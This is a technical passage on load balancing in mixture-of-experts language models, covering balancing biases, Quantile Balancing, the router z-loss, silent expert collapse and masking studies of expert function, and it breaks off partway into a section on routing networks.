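The Switch loss evens out loads by changing the router's weights, which also determine how well the router matches tokens to experts. In 2024 Wang, Gao and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company DeepSeek, separated balancing from matching by giving each expert a balancing bias, a number that the layer adds to the expert's score only when selecting experts. They adjusted the bias with a simple rule outside gradient descent. DeepSeek used the method in its V3 model that year, and most leading open models have since adopted it. The rule moves the bias slowly, in fixed steps. In July 2026 the Kimi K3 model replaced these steps with biases computed directly from the scores.

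### A bias that affects only the selection

Suppose a token's scores for four experts are 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.20, and the experts' biases are −0.10, 0, 0.02 and 0.05. The sums are 0.50, 0.55, 0.52 and 0.25, so with k = 2 the layer runs the second and third experts. Without the biases, it would have run the first and second. The layer weights the experts' outputs using the original scores, 0.55 and 0.50, so the biases affect only which experts run.

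Every bias starts at zero. After each training step, the system counts the tokens that each expert received and applies

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \text{sign}(\text{mean load} - \text{load}_i)$$

Each step lowers an expert's bias by $u$ if its load is above the mean and raises it by $u$ if its load is below, however far the load is from the mean. Suppose every token scores an overloaded expert 0.2 higher than an underloaded one. With $u$ = 0.001, the gap between their biased scores shrinks by 0.002 per step and closes after about 100 steps. In practice the preference varies between tokens, and those with the weakest preference switch first.

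The rule adds no gradient, so only the language-modelling objective trains the router. The bias still affects training indirectly, because it helps decide which experts learn from which tokens.

The rule uses the previous batch's loads because using the current batch's could let later tokens influence the processing of earlier ones. A model learning to predict the next token could exploit this. Wang, Gao and colleagues calculated how much information could leak in "expert choice" routing, where each expert picks an equal number of tokens, so the loads are perfectly balanced. With nine layers, 16 experts and an average of two experts per token, the assignments could carry about 50 bits per token, while identifying one word from their vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15.

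Using the bias instead of an auxiliary loss lowered global MaxVio from 0.72 to 0.04 in a model with 1 billion parameters and from 0.52 to 0.04 in one with 3 billion. Perplexity improved slightly, from 9.56 to 9.50 and from 7.97 to 7.92, respectively. A bias update step of 0.0001 left the loads uneven early in training, and a step of 0.01 made them fluctuate later. Changing each bias in proportion to the load error gave slightly better balance but no better perplexity, so the final method kept the fixed step.

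Han and Zhong later gave the rule some theoretical support in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025). As Hernanz summarises their result, a small enough step brings each of N experts within N − 1 tokens of its fair share. For DeepSeek-V3, each expert would be at most 255 tokens away from a fair share of about two million per batch. The guarantee assumes that the router's scores stay fixed, but they keep changing during training.

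### The evidence against the loss

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and selects eight of 256 routed experts for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes tests of the bias on two other models, each trained once with only auxiliary losses and once with only the bias. In the larger model, which has 229 billion parameters, using the bias instead of the losses raised the score on GSM8K from 70.7 to 74.5 percent and on HumanEval, a programming test, from 40.2 to 46.3 percent. Most benchmarks improved, though MMLU fell from 68.3 to 67.2 percent.

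These gains don't show that a bias is better in itself than a loss. DeepSeek's usual loss balanced each sequence separately, whereas the bias responds to load across the whole batch. When DeepSeek built a loss that also counted load over the whole batch, the difference disappeared. In models with 1 billion parameters, the validation loss was 2.258 with the sequence-wise loss and 2.253 with either the bias or the batch-wise loss. With 3 billion parameters, it was 2.085 with the sequence-wise loss and 2.080 with either of the others. This agrees with what Qiu and colleagues found about counting load over more varied text. The bias still has the advantage of achieving this result without adding a second objective that competes with language modelling.

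*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) looked for the damage inside the router. When a layer sends a token with hidden state $x$ to expert i, gradient descent adds some multiple of $x$ to the expert's router vector and to each row of its input weights. An expert that receives mostly code therefore ends up with input weights and a router vector that point in directions typical of code. Ahrac and colleagues call this "geometric coupling".

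They found signs of it in three existing models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where a higher router score correlated with a stronger response inside the chosen expert. They also removed the part of the experts' input that lay along the router vector, without changing the selection or weights. In 15 of the 16 layers of OLMoE, an open model, this raised the loss by at least 1.6 times the median increase from removing other directions that the experts use.

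An auxiliary loss disturbs the coupling because it depends on the router's probabilities for all experts, so each token moves every router vector along $x$, even those of experts that never processed it. Hidden states usually have a non-zero average, so the vectors all pick up a common component. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion parameters, one with a Switch-style loss and one with the bias, and compared the router vectors in three layers. The average cosine similarity between vectors was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the loss, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 with the bias. Averaged across the three layers, the similarity was nearly three times as high with the loss.

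Similar router vectors are not necessarily bad ones. Adding the same vector $v$ to all of them raises every expert's score for a token by the same amount, $v \cdot x$, which changes neither the top-k selection nor the softmax weights. The measured cost in perplexity was also small:

| Balancing method | MaxVio | Training perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Switch-style loss | 0.526 | 15.09 |
| Bias and a weak sequence-wise loss | 0.102 | 15.03 |
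| Bias | 0.084 | 15.01 |
| K-means router with the same bias rule | 0.037 | 15.40 |

The K-means router in the last row has no trained weights. Each expert keeps a running average of the hidden states it has received, and a token goes to the experts whose averages are most similar to it, after the usual bias is added. Its perplexity was only 2.6 percent higher than that of the learned router with a bias, which suggests that much of what a router learns is a summary of each expert's past tokens. The gap was largest when the model predicted rare tokens and vanished for the most common ones. All four results come from single runs of one small design, so they are weak evidence of how the methods would compare in a model of DeepSeek-V3's size.

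### Why the first layer is hard to balance

A fixed step limits how fast the bias can change, which matters most in the first mixture-of-experts layer. Hernanz measured how much correction the bias has to provide there by its "span", the largest bias in a layer minus the smallest. If the router scores one expert 0.1 higher than another for every token, the span must reach about 0.1 to even out their loads. Sigmoid scores lie between 0 and 1, so a difference of 1 between two biases overrides any difference in scores.

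In Hernanz's smaller model, the average span of the first layer was 0.084 with the AdamW optimiser and 0.194 with Muon. In the other six layers, the two optimisers differed by only 0.02 on average. Hernanz had expected Muon to help because it changes every expert's weights by a similar amount, however many tokens the expert receives. That should weaken the loop that makes busy experts busier. But under Muon, the shared direction in the first router's inputs gave some experts an advantage on every token.

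The advantage peaked at 0.64 to 0.99 between steps 490 and 720. Since the difference between two biases grows by at most 0.002 per step, a span of 0.8 takes at least 400 steps. The biases peaked 200 to 290 steps after the scores did, and the favoured experts were overloaded meanwhile. Quadrupling the size of the bias update halved the increase in span and removed most of the overload after the warm-up. Halving Muon's learning rate removed about three-quarters of the increase in span and slightly improved the model.

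Some developers use Muon for most of the network but keep the router on AdamW. In Hernanz's tests, this made the early overload worse, with the busiest expert receiving 6.6 times its fair share instead of 4.1, out of a possible 8. The span increased under Muon at all nine random seeds of three follow-up experiments. However, the tested models had roughly 50 to 2,000 times fewer active parameters than the models whose training recipes prompted the work.

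Larger models also have trouble balancing the first layer, even without Muon. Hernanz cites Nemotron 3 Ultra, which was trained with AdamW, a bias and a balancing loss. The busiest expert in its first mixture-of-experts layer received 4.8 times its fair share early in training and about 12 times after 12 trillion tokens, while the ratio for the median layer stayed near 1.2. DeepSeek-V3 doesn't have this problem in its first three layers because they are ordinary feed-forward layers without a router.

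### Hash routing in DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. Both have experts in every layer, but the first three layers use hash routing, which assigns experts to each token by a fixed function of the token's identity. The word "bank" goes to the same six experts in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. This router learns nothing, so the feedback loop behind routing collapse can't start. Loads can still be unequal, because a very common token always goes to the same experts. Ignoring context probably does little harm this early in the network, where a hidden state still mostly reflects the token itself.

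In the remaining layers, DeepSeek kept the bias, with the same step of 0.001. It also kept DeepSeek-V3's auxiliary loss, which applies the Switch formula within each sequence at a weight of 0.0001, a hundredth of the Switch Transformer's. This loss is meant to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence, which the bias can't correct because the same bias applies to all sequences. In the comparison by Ahrac and colleagues, adding such a loss raised perplexity only from 15.01 to 15.03.

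DeepSeek-V4's training loss sometimes jumped even when expert loads were balanced. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, and routing seemed to make those values worse. Training became more stable when the layers selected experts using the network's weights from some steps earlier and computed everything else with the current weights. This "anticipatory routing" adds about 20 percent to the time per step, so the system turns it on only for a while after a jump. DeepSeek says it doesn't yet fully understand why the technique works.

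### Biases as prices

The bias rule began as a practical fix, but it also solves a standard problem in economics and operations research. Su Jianlin (苏剑林, 2026), in *MoE World Tour*, a series of blog posts, starts from the assignment that an ideal balancer would choose. Let $s_{ti}$ be token t's score for expert i, and let $x_{ti}$ be 1 if the token goes to that expert and 0 otherwise. With T tokens and N experts, the problem is to

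$$\text{maximise } \sum_{t,i} x_{ti}\, s_{ti} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_{ti} = k, \quad \sum_t x_{ti} = \frac{Tk}{N}$$

Each token must get k experts, each expert must get its fair share of tokens, and the total score should be as high as possible.

One way to solve this is to subtract a number $\beta_i$ from every token's score for expert i and route each token to the k experts with the highest $s_{ti} - \beta_i$. Popular experts need a higher $\beta_i$ than unpopular ones, for which it may be negative. Linear programming theory guarantees that there are values of $\beta_i$ at which this selection can fill every expert exactly, and that the resulting assignment has the highest total score of any balanced one. Economists and mathematicians call these values dual prices. The balancing bias is the same quantity with the opposite sign, $b_i = -\beta_i$.

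Take four tokens and two experts, with k = 1:

| Token | Score for expert A | Score for expert B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

All four tokens prefer A. If we subtract 0.4 from every token's score for A, tokens 3 and 4 switch to B because they lose least by switching, and each expert has two tokens. The total of the original scores falls from 3.0 to 2.6. Moving tokens 1 and 2 instead would also balance the loads but would reduce the total to 1.8.

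The best prices are those that minimise

$$\Phi(\beta) = \sum_t \big(\text{sum of the } k \text{ largest } s_{ti} - \beta_i\big) + \frac{Tk}{N}\sum_i \beta_i$$

The slope of $\Phi$ with respect to $\beta_i$ is expert $i$'s fair share minus its load. Descending $\Phi$ therefore raises $\beta_i$ if the expert is overloaded and lowers it if the expert is underloaded. If every $\beta_i$ moves up or down by the same fixed amount, this is the rule of Wang, Gao and colleagues. Their rule solves the assignment problem in small steps, and in the example it would need about 150 steps to create a gap of 0.3 between the two biases.

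### Quantile Balancing in Kimi K3

Su Jianlin's method, Quantile Balancing, calculates the new price in one go. For each token, let $\alpha_t$ be the (k + 1)-th highest value of $s_{ti} - \beta_i$ under the current prices. This is the cutoff that an expert has to beat to get the token. Expert i gets the token if

$$s_{ti} - \alpha_t > \beta_i$$

To give the expert its fair share, it is enough to sort the values of $s_{ti} - \alpha_t$ over all the tokens and set the price so that exactly Tk/N of them lie above it. In statistical terms, the new price is the 1 − k/N quantile of those values. In the example, the cutoffs are the scores for B, and the values for A are 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Two of them must exceed the price, so any price between 0.3 and 0.5 will do. (With millions of tokens, the range is negligibly narrow.)

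The method has no step size to tune. Su Jianlin argues that a step size of 0.001 suits sigmoid scores and that a different score function would need a different one. DeepSeek-V4 is a partial counterexample because it replaced the sigmoid with the square root of the softplus and kept 0.001. The two functions have similar slopes near zero, 0.25 and 0.30, which may be why the same step size still worked.

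Sun's earlier *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing* (2025) also treats balancing as an assignment problem. Its method lets experts receive fewer tokens than their fair share, which rules out negative prices. Su Jianlin found that this reduced the load on popular experts but failed to raise it on neglected ones. Su Jianlin also criticises the method for updating prices before selecting experts, which could leak information about later tokens. Quantile Balancing selects experts using the old prices, then updates the prices. In Su Jianlin's tests, Quantile Balancing balanced even the first mixture-of-experts layer well, but it had little advantage in layers where fixed steps already worked.

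*Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that selects 16 of 896 routed experts per token. Its developers adopted Quantile Balancing because, as Hernanz reports, a fixed step either adapts slowly or oscillates. At that ratio, each expert's fair share is one token in 56, so its threshold is the level that about 1.8 percent of tokens exceed.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K3 |
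|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.6 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Routed experts selected per token | 8 of 256 | 6 of 384 | 16 of 896 |
| How the bias changes | Steps of 0.001, frozen for the last 500 billion tokens | Steps of 0.001 | Quantile of the previous batch |
| Balancing loss | Within sequences, weight 0.0001 | Within sequences, weight 0.0001 | None |

### Why one update is not enough

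Quantile Balancing finds the right bias for each expert, assuming the cutoffs stay fixed. But the cutoffs depend on the biases, which all change together. Neitemeier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts*, point out that a single simultaneous update therefore does not in general solve the whole assignment problem.

Six tokens and three experts are enough to show this. Each token picks one expert, so the fair share is two.

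| Token | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 3 to 6 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

At zero prices, A gets all six tokens, and each token's cutoff is B's score. A and C should each beat this cutoff on two tokens, which requires a price of 0.2 for A and −0.4 for C. B's price stays at zero. However, A and C now beat B on the same two tokens, 1 and 2, so they get one each and B gets the other four. The loads have gone from 6, 0 and 0 to 1, 4 and 1, which is better but still not balanced.

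Repeating the calculation on the same batch could improve the result, but Su Jianlin recommends updating the biases once per training step, starting from their previous values. This takes less computation and avoids fitting the biases too closely to one batch. The corrections then accumulate over many steps while the router keeps changing.

The exact method of Neitemeier and colleagues also makes one update per step, so it doesn't remove this limitation, but it computes the quantile exactly. In large training runs, each device sees only part of the batch, and some implementations average the devices' separate quantiles, which can give the wrong answer. If one device has the values 0, 0 and 0 and another has 0, 6 and 6, the average of their medians is 3, but the median of all six values is 0. Kimi K3 instead adds up histograms from all devices, which is accurate to the width of a bin. Because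 the values are 16-bit numbers, Neitemeier and colleagues can find the exact quantile with two 256-bin histograms per expert, however many tokens there are. The first counts values across all devices by their leading byte, which identifies the leading byte of the quantile. The second takes only the values with that leading byte and counts them by their second byte.

In a model with 7.5 billion parameters, global MaxVio was 0.74 with exact quantiles and 0.92 with averaged ones. These figures are for the worst layer, so they aren't comparable with the 0.04 that Wang, Gao and colleagues reported as an average over layers. With exact quantiles, the model also predicted the text of all six reported benchmarks better, though only very slightly on two. Each setting had a single run. The exact method was not compared directly with Kimi K3's histograms, which may already capture most of the gain.

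Even exact quantiles left a large imbalance within micro-batches. MaxVio was 5.38 at that level, so the busiest expert in the worst layer had more than six times its fair share. One bias per expert can't fix this, because micro-batches of code and prose need different corrections. *Kimi K3* lists "perfectly balanced expert-parallel training" among its engineering advances, but this balance must depend on more than the biases.

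Neitemeier and colleagues dealt with it by returning to gradients. Their "load-error injection" adds a small term to the gradient of each expert's scores, in proportion to how overloaded the expert is in that micro-batch. Unlike with the Switch loss, the correction to one expert's score doesn't depend on the other experts' probabilities. The injection lowered the micro-batch MaxVio to about 3.5, compared with 4.3 to 4.7 for a conventional loss. In longer runs, the weakest injection gave the highest average accuracy, 50.5 percent against 48.3 without injection, but also the worst global MaxVio, 0.94 against 0.44. Each setting was run only once, so some of this is probably noise, but it suggests that a lower MaxVio doesn't reliably mean a better model at this level of balance.

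In models that also process images, experts can have equal total loads but unequal shares of the text and image tokens. If a batch has 800 text tokens and 200 image tokens, one expert could take 500 text tokens while another takes 300 text tokens and all 200 image tokens. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) therefore extends Kimi K3's method with separate biases for text and images, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also keeps two sets. In Youtu-VL 2.0, every routed expert has the same target share of the image tokens, so none can become the main expert for images. To compensate, the model has two experts outside the router's control, one that processes every text token and one that processes every image token.

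## Experts with balanced loads but little function

Balancing methods control how many tokens each expert receives, but an expert can receive its full share and still add almost nothing to the output. Jin, Li and colleagues reported this silent collapse in their own models in an August 2026 blog post. Researchers can detect it directly with a masking test, in which they disable a set of experts and measure how much worse the model gets. Masking tests on other models have since shown that even an expert with an unusual load and full-sized outputs can be dispensable.

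### Normal loads, shrunken weights

The main test model has about 60 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for each token. Each of its 31 mixture-of-experts layers has one shared expert that processes every token and 768 routed experts, of which the router selects eight per token. A balancing bias with the usual step of 0.001 evens out the loads. Training ran for 90,000 steps, or about 280 billion tokens.

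In the lower layers, the routed experts' weight norms (the overall size of their weights) grew and then fell, ending at about a tenth of the norms in higher layers. In a longer run, some fell below a tenth of their starting values, with the worst shrinkage in the first mixture-of-experts layer. The shared experts' norms stayed normal. The training and validation losses fell as usual, and the load measures looked healthy. When Jin and colleagues masked every routed expert in an affected layer, the model's quality barely changed. The layer had become an ordinary one with the shared expert as its only network, and nearly all the computation in its routed experts was wasted.

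A tenfold shrinkage has a larger effect than it may seem to. These experts use a design called SwiGLU, which passes the input through two matrices, multiplies the results and applies a third matrix:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

SiLU is roughly proportional to its input near zero. If all three of an expert's matrices shrink to a tenth of their size, the output therefore shrinks to about a thousandth. The gradient for each matrix depends on the other two, so it falls to about a hundredth. As an expert shrinks, the gradients that could help it recover get weaker.

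### Epsilon and weight decay

The optimiser turned these weak gradients into shrinking weights. At each step, AdamW changes a weight $\theta$ by the rule

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \left( \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon} + \lambda\,\theta \right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ a running average of the weight's gradient and $v$ a running average of the squared gradient. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ normally cancels the scale of the gradient, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as weights with large ones. The constant $\varepsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, is there only to prevent division by zero. But in the lower layers, gradients were so small that $\varepsilon$ dominated the denominator. If $\sqrt{v}$ is $10^{-10}$, for example, the update is about a hundredth of its normal size.

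The last term, weight decay, pulls every weight towards zero at a rate that doesn't depend on the gradient. Jin and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1. If the learning rate averages 0.0003 over 90,000 steps, decay alone multiplies a weight by $e^{-2.7}$, or about 0.07, which is close to the shrinkage they saw.

Either lowering $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-12}$ or switching to the Muon optimiser prevented the shrinkage. Muon also has an epsilon, but adds it to the norm of a whole matrix, which is far larger than a typical entry. Jin and colleagues estimate that, for experts of this shape, Muon's usual value of $10^{-7}$ acts like an AdamW epsilon of about $10^{-11}$.

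However, the experts were hardly more useful at their normal size. Benchmark scores did not improve accordingly, and Hernanz notes that masking the experts of the Muon-trained model still changed its behavior little. The small norms were a symptom of this lack of function. According to Jin and colleagues, the first few thousand steps can settle which layers the rest of the network relies on. If the later layers learn to work without a layer's experts, changes to those experts hardly affect the loss, and their gradients vanish. A smaller epsilon makes the experts' weights update at normal speed again, but it doesn't make the later layers use them.

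### A temporary loss on the first layer

Jin and colleagues added a second prediction task to make the early experts useful before this happens. They had the model predict the next token directly from the hidden states after the first mixture-of-experts layer, and added the prediction error to the training objective. Later layers can't reduce this error, because the prediction bypasses them. The first layer's experts therefore have to learn features that help with prediction, and later layers can start to build on those features. Once later layers do so, the main objective keeps the experts in use without the extra loss.

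In a model with 180 billion parameters, the extra loss was on for only 4,000 of 135,000 training steps, or 3 percent. It kept the norms from collapsing, improved the validation loss and the load balance, and raised scores by 2.8 points on MMLU and 4.8 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test. These gains are large for such a brief change, and they support the explanation because the repairs that acted only on the size of the weights brought no comparable benefit.

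All of this evidence comes from one blog post by Jin and colleagues, who chose a sparser, narrower and deeper model than usual to make the failure easier to produce. In their model, each token uses one in 96 of the routed experts, compared with one in 56 in Kimi K3 and one in 32 in DeepSeek-V3. The results show that silent collapse can happen and how it happens, but they don't show how common it is in ordinary designs.

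Hernanz lists several cases in which other developers had visible trouble with their lowest layers. In preliminary runs of Laguna M.1, experts in the first three mixture-of-experts layers began to collapse after about 450 billion tokens, one layer after another, until training diverged. Trinity Large's developers responded to a collapse with six changes at once, so it is unclear which of them helped.

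### What an audit of released models found

Jin and colleagues also report collapsed layers in three models from other companies, MiMo-v2.5-pro, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Max, so the condition isn't limited to their own unusual design. In some layers of Kimi K3, they found that the balancing bias overrode the router's first choice for more than 70 percent of tokens. Occasionally it promoted an expert that the router's own scores ranked below 400th out of 896.

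The 70 percent override rate may not mean that the router selects experts badly. If the router scores the same expert highest for nearly all tokens, the bias has to override that choice for most of them to even out the loads. The part of the scores that depends on the token remains after this correction, so the selection can still suit the input. A high override rate therefore shows that the router scores some experts much higher than others for all tokens. Testing whether the final selection is good requires changing it and measuring the effect.

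### The router z-loss

The same group published a study of the router z-loss, a term that many developers add to the training objective. Zoph and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to keep the router's raw scores, called logits, from growing too large. Computers often store these scores in 16-bit formats that are coarse for large numbers. In one common format, neighbouring values between 64 and 128 are half a unit apart, and an error of a quarter of a unit changes an expert's softmax weight by up to 28 percent relative to another's. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* gives the formula, for T tokens and E experts, as

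$$L_z = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\ln \sum_{i=1}^{E} e^{q_{ti}}\Big)^2$$

For a token with the scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, the logarithm is 2.45 and the penalty is 6.0. Subtracting 2.45 from all four scores reduces the penalty to zero and leaves the softmax weights unchanged.

This also shows that the z-loss isn't a balancing loss. A router that gives one expert a weight of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each, on every token, has a z-loss of zero if its scores are the logarithms of those weights. Yet Li, Jin and colleagues find that people widely use the z-loss to balance loads. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026), for instance, introduces it with the Switch loss to prevent expert collapse, although it describes the z-loss as a penalty on large logits. It uses a coefficient of 0.001, while *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* uses 0.0001 and treats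 the z-loss purely as a numerical safeguard.

In experiments on models with about 50 billion parameters, Li and colleagues found that a large z-loss coefficient causes the experts in the last layer to collapse catastrophically. The last layers are at risk because a few experts there tend to produce most of the output. The same coefficient helped the first layers, where the usual problem is that experts differ too little. A developer who judged the z-loss by an average over all layers could therefore miss the damage.

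The z-loss may also explain part of the evidence against the Switch loss. In the comparison by Ahrac and colleagues, the model with the Switch-style loss had more similar router vectors, but it was also the only model that used the z-loss. For any token, the Switch loss's derivatives with respect to the experts' scores add up to zero, so under plain gradient descent it can't move the average of the router vectors. The z-loss can, because its derivative has the same sign for every expert. With 64 experts and scores near zero, the logarithm in its formula is ln 64, or about 4.2, so the z-loss lowers all the scores together and gives every router vector a shared component. AdamW rescales gradients, so this argument is only approximate. A run with the Switch loss alone would show which term made the vectors similar.

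### Counting mixing weight instead of tokens

Li and colleagues also propose a variant of MaxVio that adds up each expert's weights in the layer's output instead of counting its tokens. Suppose 100 tokens each go to two of four experts. Fifty go to experts A and B with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other fifty go to C and D with weights of 0.5 each. Every expert receives 50 tokens, so the usual MaxVio is zero. The total weights are 45 for A, 5 for B and 25 each for C and D, so A contributes the most and B very little. MaxVio by mixing weight is (45 − 25)/25 = 0.8, which shows this imbalance.

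The total weight is what Shazeer and colleagues called importance and balanced in 2017. Later methods mostly kept only the token count, so the new measure restores a quantity that developers had stopped tracking.

A related measure is the gap between the highest router score and the lowest score among the selected experts. If the gap is tiny, the selected experts are almost interchangeable with one another and probably with the next few candidates. Li and colleagues recorded both measures in every layer of a model with 512 experts, eight of them active per token. With AdamW, early layers were more prone to weak preferences and redundant experts, while later layers were more prone to domination by a few experts. Like the work on silent collapse, these results come from a blog post about very sparse models, and Li and colleagues expect them to apply mainly to other very sparse models.

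Mixing weights don't include the size of an expert's output. If the outputs of all 768 experts in a layer shrink to a tenth of their size, the mixing weights can stay the same. *REAP the Experts* (2025) ranks experts by both their router weights and the average size of their activations. Removing the lowest-ranked half of the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2 had almost no effect on code generation, though some of the removed experts may matter for other tasks.

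*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025), however, found that removing just three particular experts significantly worsened a model's perplexity. An average over hundreds of experts would hide the effect of so few, so masking tests need to cover individual experts as well as whole layers.

### Image experts in Kimi-VL

In *Lit Up but Not Needed* (November 2026), Ge, Li and colleagues tested whether models need the experts that receive almost only image tokens to understand images. They studied three released models that process both text and images, and counted an expert as image-only if its share of the image tokens was above the equal share and more than ten times its share of the text tokens.

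They disabled experts in two ways. Re-routing removes an expert from the selection and sends its tokens to the next-best experts, which tests whether other experts can replace it. Zeroing keeps the selection but discards the expert's output, which tests whether the model needs any output there. They also applied each method to image tokens alone and to text tokens alone, to find out which type of token the experts matter for.

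Kimi-VL uses a bias to balance the load across its experts. When Ge and colleagues set the bias to zero in the finished model, the number of image-only experts fell from 144 to 53. The share of image selections going to the eight experts that image tokens used most in each layer rose from 27 to 54 percent. No benchmark score changed by more than 5 points. Disabling the image-only experts also lowered scores by at most 5 points on any benchmark, with or without the bias. Each benchmark had only about 120 questions, so 5 points is about six questions, which is within the noise. Most of the image-only experts were apparently image-only because the bias spread image tokens over experts that text rarely used.

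The table gives average changes over five image benchmarks, in percentage points.

| | Qwen3-VL | Kimi-VL | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only experts | 727 of 6,144 | 144 of 1,664 | 123 of 3,840 |
| Image-only experts removed | −0.8 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Equally many random experts removed | −2.4 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| All routed experts zeroed for image tokens | −3.0 | −2.0 | −25.5 |
| All routed experts zeroed for text tokens | −45.0 | −37.2 | −37.0 |

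In Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, the routed experts contribute little at image tokens, so the image-only ones are unsurprisingly dispensable. The exception is reading text inside images, which got clearly worse in both models when all experts were off. Gemma-4 does depend on its experts at image tokens, but its image-only experts were still no more important than random ones. Ge and colleagues don't know why Gemma-4 differs.

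The clearest evidence that load is a poor measure of function comes from a comparison within Qwen3-VL. Among the experts with the highest image loads, 344 served almost only images and 424 served text as well. The two sets received 16.5 and 17.7 percent of the image selections. Removing the first set lowered accuracy over eight benchmarks by 0.7 points, and removing the second lowered it by 31.5. Nearly all of the larger loss came from text tokens, since disabling the second set only at image tokens lowered accuracy by 1.0 point.

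The image-only experts produced outputs of ordinary size, unlike the shrunken experts that Jin and colleagues found. Their output norm relative to the input was 0.175, compared with 0.164 across all experts. These experts also received the detailed and informative parts of images. Checking loads, weights or output sizes would therefore have revealed nothing wrong with them.

Load was more useful for finding experts to remove than experts to keep. Removing the 727 least-used experts of Qwen3-VL barely reduced performance. When Ge and colleagues also removed the image-only experts, bringing the total removed to about a quarter of all experts, no benchmark score fell by more than 5 points. Removing a random quarter lowered one benchmark score by about 12 points.

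### Tying router scores to what experts can do

A router has no direct access to its experts' weights, so it has to learn by trial and error which expert suits which token. *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* (Lv, Ma et al., ICLR 2026) adds a training term that makes each router vector match its expert's abilities.

The method uses an expert's router vector as a stand-in for the tokens the expert receives, since tokens similar to that vector get the highest scores. In each training step, it multiplies the entries of every router vector by small random factors, feeds the result into the first matrix of every expert, and records how strongly the expert responds. Let $M_{ij}$ be the size of expert j's response to the stand-in for expert i. For n experts, the loss is

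$$L = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i}\Big[\max(M_{ij} - \alpha M_{ii},\, 0) + \max(M_{ji} - \alpha M_{ii},\, 0)\Big]$$

With $\alpha$ = 1, the loss is zero only if each stand-in gets its strongest response from its own expert, and each expert responds most strongly to its own stand-in. Suppose expert A's response is 3 to its own stand-in and 1 to B's, while expert B's response is 2 to its own stand-in and 4 to A's. B then responds more strongly to A's stand-in than A does (4 against 3), and more strongly to A's stand-in than to its own (4 against 2). These violations have sizes 1 and 2, so the loss is 3/4. A smaller $\alpha$ requires a wider margin and hence more specialised experts.

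The method needs only $n^2$ responses per layer, however many tokens are in the batch. It lowered training speed by less than 1 percent and adds no overhead after training. In a model with 15 billion parameters and 256 experts, scores on all eight reported benchmarks improved by 0.4 to 2.2 points, while the load balance hardly changed. MMLU rose from 63.2 to 64.6 percent and GSM8K from 45.2 to 45.8.

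Lv and colleagues also measured the mismatch in a 3-billion-parameter model trained without the new loss. To make the loss zero in every layer, they had to raise $\alpha$ to 5, so in at least one layer a mismatched response was more than four times as strong as the matching one. With $\alpha$ = 1, the loss was highest in the first layer (0.87) and next highest in the last (0.50). Li and colleagues found problems at the same depths in their much sparser models.

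This can be consistent with the finding by Ahrac and colleagues that ordinary training couples routers and experts, because router scores can correlate with expert responses even if the selected expert doesn't respond most strongly. Ahrac and colleagues blame the Switch loss for weakening the coupling, and Lv and colleagues used that loss in their models. But the router vectors in those models were nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.15, so similar router vectors can't explain the mismatch. Forcing the vectors to be exactly perpendicular helped only a little.

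Too much coupling can lower accuracy. With 64 experts, $\alpha$ = 1 worked best, and stricter values lowered accuracy but still beat the ordinary model. With 256 experts, the best value was 0.5. A token's experts have to work together, and very narrow specialists may not form a good group for every token.

The loss also uses the strength of an expert's response to measure its ability. The image-only experts in Qwen3-VL produced full-sized outputs that the model didn't need, so a strong response isn't necessarily useful. Lv and colleagues judged their method by benchmark scores and didn't mask experts to see whether more of them had become necessary. They also used a Switch-style loss in all their runs, so it's unclear how much the method would help a model balanced by a bias.

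## Routers that learn only from the option they chose

Most routers get no feedback on the options they didn't choose, so a router can settle on a poor option and stay there because its training data doesn't show that another would have done better. Balancing methods spread the load more widely, but they don't show how different options would perform on the same input.

### Module collapse in routing networks

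In *Routing Networks*, Rosenbaum, Klinger and Riemer (2017) built image classifiers whose router picks one module (a small block of the network), applies it, and uses the result to pick the next. They trained the router by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward, such as +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one. They trained the modules at the same time by gradient descent.

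For their test, they split the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 photo collection into groups of five. The network had to pick the right class within a group, so guessing would give 20 percent accuracy. It reached 60 percent with a separate router for each group, but only 44 percent with a single router for all the groups. The single router often used just one or two modules at each step, and they suspected that it had received too little signal early in training.

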